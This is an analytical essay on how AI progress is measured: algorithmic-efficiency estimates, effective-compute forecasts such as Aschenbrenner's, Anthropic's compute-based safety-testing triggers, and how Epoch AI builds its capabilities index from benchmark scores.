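Even a correct catch-up rate doesn't measure how fast efficiency improves at the frontier. Measuring that requires knowing how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model, and nobody runs that experiment because it would cost too much. Distillation widens the difference between the catch-up rate and the frontier rate. If the largest training run so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can let someone match the resulting model with much less, but Epoch AI notes that it won't produce a better model from another 10^25 FLOP. A rate of 20× or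 60× is therefore much more useful for predicting how soon smaller developers will be able to train a model as good as today's best than for predicting how good the best model will be by then.

### How one old invention becomes yearly progress

A model from 2023 can be more efficient than one from 2014 without a steady flow of inventions in between. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs at several scales to find the source of the gains. (Hans Gundlach is also the first author of *The Price of Progress*.) Their old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard choice for language models before the Transformer replaced it.

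In the first version of the paper, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP to reach the same loss. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the Transformer's advantage was 26×.

Now suppose a developer trains a Transformer at the smaller scale and then, without changing the design, increases its compute 5× a year. It reaches the larger scale after about 2.1 years. Measured against the LSTM, its efficiency has risen from 6.3× to 26×, or about 2× a year:

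(26 / 6.3)^(1/2.1) ≈ 2.0

Nobody invented anything in those two years. All the growth comes from using more compute on an existing design, but anyone who measures progress against the LSTM will record it as better algorithms. If they then multiply it by the growth in compute, they will probably describe the product as the combined effect of two separate trends, even though the growth in compute caused the apparent improvement in algorithms.

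The advantage grows because the loss falls faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs. With C for training compute, the fitted curves are:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

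Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extended these curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they treated as the 2025 frontier, and estimated a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. Switching to an early form of the Transformer contributed 846×, and Chinchilla rebalancing, which also matters more at larger scales, contributed nearly 10×. Everything else together contributed only about 2.5×. Four later refinements to the Transformer would have given 3.4× if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they gave 1.3×.

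The rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. For a series of increasingly large Transformers with the same modern design, the paper finds that efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to a slightly simpler Transformer, their efficiency advantage is a constant 2×, so the growth rate is zero.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, used the paper's results to estimate how much algorithms would have improved without more compute. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that smaller gain would have come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

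All of this relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2025 extends them more than a millionfold. Small changes in the slopes change the result greatly over that distance. The first version of the paper put the total gain by 2023 at 6,930×, and a later one puts it at 3,360×. In the later version, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, even with the experimental result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. The two inventions account for most of the gain throughout that range, so this conclusion is more reliable than any of the totals.

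The paper's "frontier" was also far below the largest training runs. It followed a trend for notable models in general, and 2 × 10^23 FLOP is about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

The paper may also understate how much the benefit of other inventions depends on scale. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, Gundlach and colleagues used a constant 2× gain from earlier research. Forethought cites two other studies that estimate gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute.

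The eight-month figure may not be mostly an effect of scale. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that because Ho and colleagues had many models of different sizes from the same years, their equation could in principle separate the effects of compute and time. In practice the two rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues had also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted about as well as the one they chose. In a review for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho accepted that earlier estimates, including his own, had mostly failed to account for dependence on scale. Byrnes complains that people easily misunderstand the result, but he doesn't call the original analysis a mistake.

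### Better algorithms or better data

Models improved in 2025 even though their training compute barely grew. Scaling up the Transformer can't explain this, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason. Millidge (2025) had made the general case for data the year before, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributed nearly all of the difference to the data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what the benchmarks test.

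Millidge was arguing from experience and said he had no detailed evidence. He suggested testing his argument by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han published a test of this kind in September 2026. They took a public model recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

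Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but that number is the ratio of two multipliers. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the gain and recipes for one third. The product of the two multipliers is 44×, but models with the newest recipe and data were only about 15 times as efficient as models with the oldest recipe and data. That is 1.57× a year, well below Ho's 3×.

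The figure may be low because the experiment was too small to capture gains that appear only at scale, and because it left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts. The experiment may also exaggerate the importance of data for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful as compute grew.

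Better data also explains some estimates better than others. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, and Byrnes argues that better training data improves this only slightly. Better data can improve benchmark scores a great deal, so it probably matters more for the catch-up estimates. However, Ho and colleagues said their method couldn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

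Sometimes improvements in data and algorithms can't be clearly separated. A commenter on Byrnes's post gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games it played against itself. The games were data, but they existed only because of a better algorithm. The same is true of much of the reinforcement learning in today's reasoning models, where the practice tasks and the training method would be useless without each other.

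Distillation is even harder to classify. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 FLOP training a large model, then uses its outputs and another 10^24 FLOP to train a small model that performs as well. The usual accounting treats this as a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the two runs together took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's 2019 training run cost about $43,000. It used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at $8 per chip per hour. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100s and costs $73.

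The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. That is close to the three estimates at the start, but it's a ratio of dollars, so it includes cheaper hardware. Byrnes suggested a rough breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
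| Tuning for the hardware and setup | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| All four | 600× | 2.5× |

Byrnes guessed every factor in the breakdown except hardware, which comes from a trend published by Epoch AI. By these numbers, software and data together improved 100-fold, or 1.9× a year, while learning algorithms in the narrow sense improved only 1.26× a year. Patel and Han later measured 1.24× a year for model recipes, which gives some support to Byrnes's guess, though the two categories don't match exactly.

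A gain of 100× is also far below what the larger estimates imply. Seven years at 3× a year would give a gain of about 2,200×, and seven years at 10× a year would give ten million. Nanochat probably isn't the cheapest possible way to match GPT-2, and progress may be faster for more capable models or may have sped up recently. But it's hard to believe that a rate like 10× a year applied at GPT-2's level for the whole period.

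### The estimates in 2026

In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. Unlike his 2024 estimate, this one covers post-training as well as pre-training. He added that his best guess might be different on another day.

Ho saw a problem with his own estimate of 10× a year. It would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two designs are fairly similar. He thought better data and dependence on scale both helped explain the discrepancy, but wasn't sure they were enough.

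He still defended "several times a year" as a rough description, because different methods had all produced rapid rates, as had AI companies' figures for image models. Ho also estimated a rate of 2× to 5× a year from the gap in MMLU scores between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, two models trained with the same amount of compute. Amodei's guess also supports the description, though less strongly if it includes hardware improvements.

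The estimates are easier to compare with their quantities written out:

| Source | What fell | Performance held fixed | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute | Loss on standard texts | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× |
| *On the Origin*, first version | Pre-training compute, as scale grew | Loss | 2012 to 2023 | 2.2× |
| Forethought | Pre-training compute, at 10^18 FLOP | Loss | 2017 to 2025 | 1.9× |
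| Patel and Han | Pre-training compute, up to 10^19 FLOP | Ten easy benchmarks | 2019 to 2025 | 1.6× |
| Analysis of December 2025 | Training compute, for catching up | Artificial Analysis index | 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training compute | General capability | early 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running, without hardware gains | Benchmark scores | recent years | 3× |

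The two estimates from the second half of 2026, by Forethought and by Patel and Han, are the lowest in the table. Both concern pre-training at small scales, and much of the recent improvement came from post-training, so they don't refute Epoch AI's 10×. Epoch AI's page *AI software progress*, which lists its work on the subject up to September 2026, has no newer overall estimate.

Some forecasts depend heavily on which of these numbers is used. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or more human researchers. They did in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, and he found that existing estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations in the fifth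 with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

Efficiency in Tadepalli's model is how much research trained AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. Epoch AI's 10× describes the compute needed to train them, so it can't go directly into the model as the rate for running them. The model uses logarithmic growth rates, so replacing 3× a year with 10× would roughly double the efficiency term and make an explosion look much more likely.

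## Effective compute and forecasts made in orders of magnitude

Forecasters who want a single rate for AI progress often use growth in effective compute. If compute grows 5× a year and software improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The factors soon become unwieldy when multiplied, so forecasters usually add OOMs instead.

The best-known forecast of this kind is "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

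### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high schooler. He estimated how much effective compute separated the two models and asked whether the same amount would be added again by the end of 2027.

| Term | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Basis of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 ("very likely") to 3 ("plausible") | past trend, expected investment and rumours |
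| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3, best guess 2 | trends in older models |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 | the two rows above |
| "Unhobbling" | no total | no total | separate examples |

Aschenbrenner's best guess is 5 OOMs, but its parts, 2 from compute and 2 from algorithms, add up to 4. He doesn't explain the difference. He may have been counting on the larger data centre, or on a period longer than the "four years" he wrote of. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 4.8 years before the end of 2027. At his rate of 1 OOM a year, half from compute and half from algorithms, that period gives 4.8 OOMs.

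The extra OOM matters because his main claim was that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was coming, and 4 OOMs would be less than his lowest estimate of that jump. He also expected compute to grow only about half as fast as it had between those two models, so better algorithms would have to make up much of the difference.

The past compute figures were the closest to measurements in the sum, but the estimate for GPT-4 still covered a fivefold range. The efficiency rate of 0.5 OOMs a year came from studies of image classifiers up to 2021 and of language models up to 2023, including the one by Ho and colleagues. Four years at that rate would give 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2, so Aschenbrenner used his judgment and took 1 OOM as a conservative minimum.

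He also noted that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by "nearly 3 OOMs" in under two years. In a footnote, he multiplies a 20-fold fall by a 30-fold one, which gives 600×, or 2.8 OOMs. These falls are in the cost of running a model, and he acknowledged that training efficiency may not have improved by the same amount.

Aschenbrenner used his own judgment to convert OOMs into ability. He had one earlier jump as a guide, and he described it in school ages, a comparison he called "highly imperfect". Steady improvement with each OOM doesn't imply that five more will take models from the level of a high schooler to that of a researcher. He warned that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of training data.

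Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step, giving it tools, or training it to be helpful. He thought these gains were about as important as the ones he counted, but he left them out of his total because they were hard to put on the same scale. Some later summaries add 0.5 OOMs a year for unhobbling, which raises his total from 10× a year to 32×.

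### The forecast in late 2026

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, the largest training runs would reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the largest runs may be close to Aschenbrenner's projection.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is under five times GPT-4's compute, an increase of less than 0.7 orders of magnitude in more than three years. In a discussion of the disclosure on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in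 two* had estimated Mythos's training compute at around 10^27 FLOP from Anthropic's overall supply of compute.

Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models but later concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26. Outsiders now often have to guess even the best-measured term in the sum, and a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three.

The efficiency row is even harder to check. Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50× a year would give between 1.4 and 8.2 OOMs from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. That span includes nearly all of Aschenbrenner's range, but also forecasts very different from his.

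*How did Leopold do?*, a scorecard from March 2026, nonetheless rated algorithmic efficiency as ahead of his predictions. Claude did most of the analysis from web searches, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini, so that verdict deserves little weight. The scorecard also rated benchmark results as broadly in line with the essay and tool use as on track, but found that the predicted "drop-in coworker" had not arrived. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 three months later, so the verdict on coworkers is already old. When the scorecard was written, the essay's deadline for AGI was still more than a year away.

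Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay that if GPT-4's training took three months, a leading developer in 2027 could train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so that would require a speedup of 5.1 OOMs. A speedup of 4 OOMs would reduce the training time to 13 minutes.

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month. It projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, or one every 3.2 hours. Doing one run a minute at the Wisconsin site would require software about 190 times as efficient as GPT-4's. Improvement of 3× a year for 4.8 years would give almost exactly that.

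So the claim about GPT-4 may well come true, at least as an average over many models trained in parallel. But the task is to match an old model, so the right efficiency rate is the catch-up rate, from which we can infer little about the frontier.

Aschenbrenner also foresaw much of what drove progress after 2024. He suggested that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their errors and think for longer, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months later. He deserves credit for that prediction, but it doesn't support his sum, because he had put these gains under unhobbling, the one term without a total. If capability has kept up with his forecast while some frontier models used far less compute than his trend implied, the forecast's success didn't come from counting OOMs of compute.

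### What effective compute assumes

The best argument for effective compute is that it puts hardware and software progress on one scale, so forecasters can calculate how much faster one must improve to offset a slowdown in the other. Suppose a chip shortage cut the growth of training compute from 5× to 2.5× a year. To keep effective compute growing 15× a year, software would then have to improve 6× a year instead of 3×. Forecasters couldn't calculate this from raw compute alone or from a list of new algorithms.

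Nesov did a calculation of this kind after Anthropic's disclosure. Some proposed international agreements on AI depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and backslashN worried that dangerous models might soon need too little compute to be noticed. Nesov replied that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods were three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows which guesses the answer depends on. His *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same axis to compare future models that differ in compute, design and available data.

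Effective compute can also explain why xAI's Grok 4 did no better than GPT-5 despite using about five times the training compute. Transformer reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had. If so, the two models would be about equal in effective compute. But this reasoning is circular if the estimate of a model's efficiency comes from its score, because effective compute will then always explain the score. Predicting anything requires an efficiency estimate from another source.

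Treating better software as equivalent to more hardware works only if a software improvement is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Epoch AI illustrates this with a line on a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute. Better software moves the line to the left, and the size of the move is the efficiency gain. A single number describes the gain if the new line is parallel to the old one, but if the new line is steeper, the gain depends on where along the line someone measures it.

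On a hypothetical test, an old method and a new method both score 20 points at 10^22 FLOP. For each additional order of magnitude of compute, the old method gains 10 points and the new one gains 12.

| Training compute | Old method | New method | Compute the old method needs to match the new one | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 20 | 20 | 10^22 | 1× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 44 | 10^24.4 | 2.5× |
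| 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 68 | 10^26.8 | 6.3× |

A developer that uses the new method and goes from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP has raised its training compute by 2 OOMs. Its effective compute has risen by 2.4 OOMs if measured in the old method's compute, or 2 OOMs if measured in the new method's. Both figures are correct, and the 0.4 OOM difference involves no new invention. In general, each OOM of real compute adds R OOMs of effective compute measured in the old method's compute, where R is the new slope divided by the old one (1.2 here).

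Experiments with old and new model designs suggest that algorithmic gains depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts AI companies' own figures only slightly, because they probably measure progress every few months. A company that compares this quarter's method with last quarter's, at its current scale, counts each invention once, when it adopts it. The distortion is much larger for outsiders who use a decade-old design as the baseline. If Davidson is right about how companies measure progress, their internal figures would be far better inputs for a forecast than outsiders' estimates, but companies rarely publish them.

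Some improvements aren't equivalent to any amount of extra compute. If the old method levels off at 60 points and a new model scores 70, no amount of compute would let the old method match it. The new model's effective compute is then infinite, which is useless in a forecast. The same happens when a model gains a new kind of ability. A text-only model can't describe a photograph, however much text its developer trains it on.

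Reasoning models come close to this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The following figures for four OpenAI models come from a summary of his article in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are on AECI, a capabilities index similar to Epoch AI's.

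| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same effective compute when it is measured by loss, but they are 15.5 points apart on the index. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning training rises 6 points a year, so the gap equals about 2.6 years of that kind of progress, or roughly 1,000× in effective compute at 15× a year. The calculation is crude, since it treats the two indexes as one scale and assumes a steady 15× a year. But o1's effective compute could be 1× or 1,000× that of GPT-4o, depending on the measure. The two measures also rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders.

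### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying rates is safe only when no gain appears in more than one of them. A forecaster who has multiplied 5× for training compute by 3× for software might notice that chip performance per dollar also grows 1.49× a year, and multiply by that too:

5 × 3 × 1.49 ≈ 22× a year.

This counts better chips twice, because they are already one of the reasons that training compute grows 5× a year. The error compounds, so after three years the product is about 11,200× instead of about 3,400×, which is 3.3 times too large. A forecaster would then expect 5 OOMs of effective compute after 3.7 years instead of 4.2.

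The chip figure belongs in a calculation that starts from the growth in training cost in dollars, where 3.5 × 1.49 × 3 gives about 15.6×, close to the correct answer. A forecaster who starts from the growth in operations should leave it out.

Other overlaps are harder to spot. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that Anthropic trains a model with its chips running at 60% of their peak speed. Anthropic then buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40%. Engineers rewrite the software and bring utilization back to 60%.

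Suppose the company went from 10,000 chips to 20,000. The useful output changes like this, counted in chips running at full speed:

| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the software work | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

Suppose output has doubled. We could attribute the full 2× to more compute and none of it to better algorithms. We could also attribute 1.33× to compute and 1.5× to algorithms, which multiply to about 2×. It would be a mistake to combine the 2× for compute from the first account with the 1.5× for algorithms from the second and report 3×, because that counts the algorithmic improvement twice.

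Byrnes gives a similar example with new chips that can do faster, less precise arithmetic. Engineers have to adapt the training software before the model can use this arithmetic, and the price then falls by a factor of 1.3. The engineers may record this as an algorithmic gain while outsiders record it as better hardware.

He suspects this kind of double counting in Amodei's 4× a year, though he admits the figure still confuses him. Gains from tuning also have a ceiling, since utilization can't exceed 100%. A company at 40% can improve by at most 2.5×, so a forecaster shouldn't extend a good year of tuning into an exponential trend.

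### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic has also used effective compute to decide when to run safety tests. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the tests and safeguards it promises for increasingly capable models. It committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

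Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques, and it planned to track this with measures such as test-set loss. In principle, a developer can plot loss against compute for models trained with older methods, then find the compute at which that curve reaches the new model's loss. On the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, quadrupling compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 12%.

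How often the trigger would go off depends heavily on how fast software improves. If compute grows 5× a year and software doesn't improve, effective compute takes about 10 months to rise fourfold. If software also improves 3× a year, it takes 6 months, and if software improves 10× a year, it takes 4.

In June 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, previously its best model, but hadn't reached the fourfold threshold that required safety tests. Anthropic ran the tests anyway, but under such a rule a company could release a clearly better model without having to test it.

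Anthropic revised the policy that October. It kept the factor of four but tied it to automated tests in areas relevant to risk, and it replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and related methods. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has informally estimated post-training gains at 3× a year. Six months at that rate gives 1.7×, so the time-based trigger can apply before improvements reach 4×. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a threshold based on the pace of AI progress.

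The time limit was an important backup. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pre-training loss, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capabilities index. A trigger based only on that loss would have registered almost no change between them.

Loss is nonetheless back in the policy debate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

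He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Reasoning models arrived during the slow period, when scores on the capabilities index began to rise more than twice as fast as before. A regulator watching only the loss would have seen little of that acceleration.

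Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures it on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on pre-training loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover and which could be more dangerous.

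## Benchmark scores and capability indexes

Most public arguments about the pace of AI rely on test results. Since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people have used such results to argue both that AI has "hit a wall" and that it is accelerating.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that GPT-5 was a bigger advance over GPT-4 (0.99 units on the paper's scale) than GPT-4 was over an early GPT-3 model (0.61 units). Many people had the opposite impression, and the paper suggests this was partly because OpenAI had released so many good models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which was released two months before GPT-5.

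Ho and colleagues warned that their scores for early models were unreliable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later extended the index back to 2021. If the comparison on the extended index starts from InstructGPT, a refined GPT-3, the first jump is 21 points and GPT-5's is 24. GPT-5's jump is then 1.1 times as large as the first, instead of 1.6 times.

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that by spring 2026 most people were debating whether AI had plateaued, while people in Silicon Valley were debating whether its progress was exponential or faster. Much of his case relies on Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Outside estimates placed the model on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, but Anthropic's version of the index placed it well above that trend.

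Either side could have found support in the index by choosing the right months. These rates come from the record scores that Epoch AI published:

| Period | Best score at start | Best score at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August to 17 November 2025 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 1 |
| 18 November 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 153.1 | 161.7 | 20 |
| 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 15 |

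Neither the three flat months before 18 November 2025 nor the later burst was a good guide to the long run. The flat months could have been cited as evidence that progress had stalled, but they ended when Google released Gemini 3 Pro and the record rose by almost 3 points. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, reaches about 165.8 in mid-September, close to the score of 166 that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra that month.

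### Two tests and four ways to compare them

Single tests leave even more room for choice. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the first benchmark and 41.3% on the second.

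| Comparison | Humanity's Last Exam | Remote Labor Index | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 66.2 | 38.8 | Exam |
| New score divided by old | 9.3× | 16.5× | Labor index |
| Old error rate divided by new | 3.6× | 1.7× | Exam |
| Gain in log-odds | 3.5 | 3.3 | Nearly equal |

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the exam, the odds rose from 0.087 (8 ÷ 92) to 2.88 (74.2 ÷ 25.8), so the log-odds rose by 3.5.

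The best comparison depends on the question. A client with many freelance projects may care that an agent now completes 16 times as many of them. Someone who has to check every exam answer for mistakes may care more that the number of mistakes has fallen by a factor of 3.6. Log-odds are a reasonable default because they treat success and failure symmetrically and don't compress changes near 0% or 100%, but they don't measure ability directly either.

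When the first score is very low, a small change in it also changes the ratio a lot. If the best agent had completed 1.5% of the freelance projects instead of 2.5%, the ratio would be 27.5× instead of 16.5×.

The paired scores were also measured under different conditions. Fable 5.2 took the exam with tools, while the models in the original paper had none, so some of the gain may come from the tools. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 ran at a high effort setting, and the software around the agents may have changed too. In both cases the benchmark's makers reported the old score and the model's developer reported the new one.

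The two exam scores are also about 22 months apart, while the two freelance-work scores are about 13 months apart. The nearly equal gains in log-odds are therefore roughly 1.9 a year on the exam and 3.1 a year on freelance work.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

Epoch AI's index also works with log-odds, but it adjusts for how hard each test is and how sharply it separates models. The formula is

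score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the capability of a model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), called the logistic function, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. For a single benchmark, the formula can be turned around:

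C = D + (log-odds of the score) / α.

The slope determines how many index points a given improvement corresponds to. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
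| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Nearly equal log-odds gains on two tests mean equal progress only if the tests have equal slopes. A gain of 3.4 in log-odds corresponds to about 43 points at WeirdML's slope and 16 at ARC-AGI's.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models that have taken several tests link those tests to one another. Suppose model X scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a medium one, while model Y scores 80% on the medium test and 20% on a hard one. The log-odds are 1.39 for 80% and -1.39 for 20%. If all three tests have a slope of 0.1, X is 13.9 points below the difficulty of the medium test and Y is 13.9 points above it, so Y is about 28 points more capable than X. The hard test is about 55 points harder than the easy one by the same method, even though no model took both.

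Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks, and the index covers 264 models.

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment, because scores near either extreme are weak evidence of a model's capability.

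The fit doesn't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes, so Epoch AI has to set the scores of two models by hand.

### The assumed curve sets the size of a point

Fixing the scores of two models sets the scale's zero and unit, just as fixing two temperatures does for Celsius. But a point may not represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. That depends on the S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is simple and roughly fits how benchmark scores rise.

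Suppose three successive models score 50%, 75% and 95% on the same test. On the logistic curve, their positions are 0, 1.10 and 2.94, divided by the slope. The second step is 1.7 times as large as the first, so progress seems to be speeding up. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability until they reach 100%, the steps are 25 and 20 points, and progress seems to be slowing down.

Ho and colleagues fitted both curves to their data. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line with flat ends explained 86.8%, and both predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, so we don't know exactly how large each step was.

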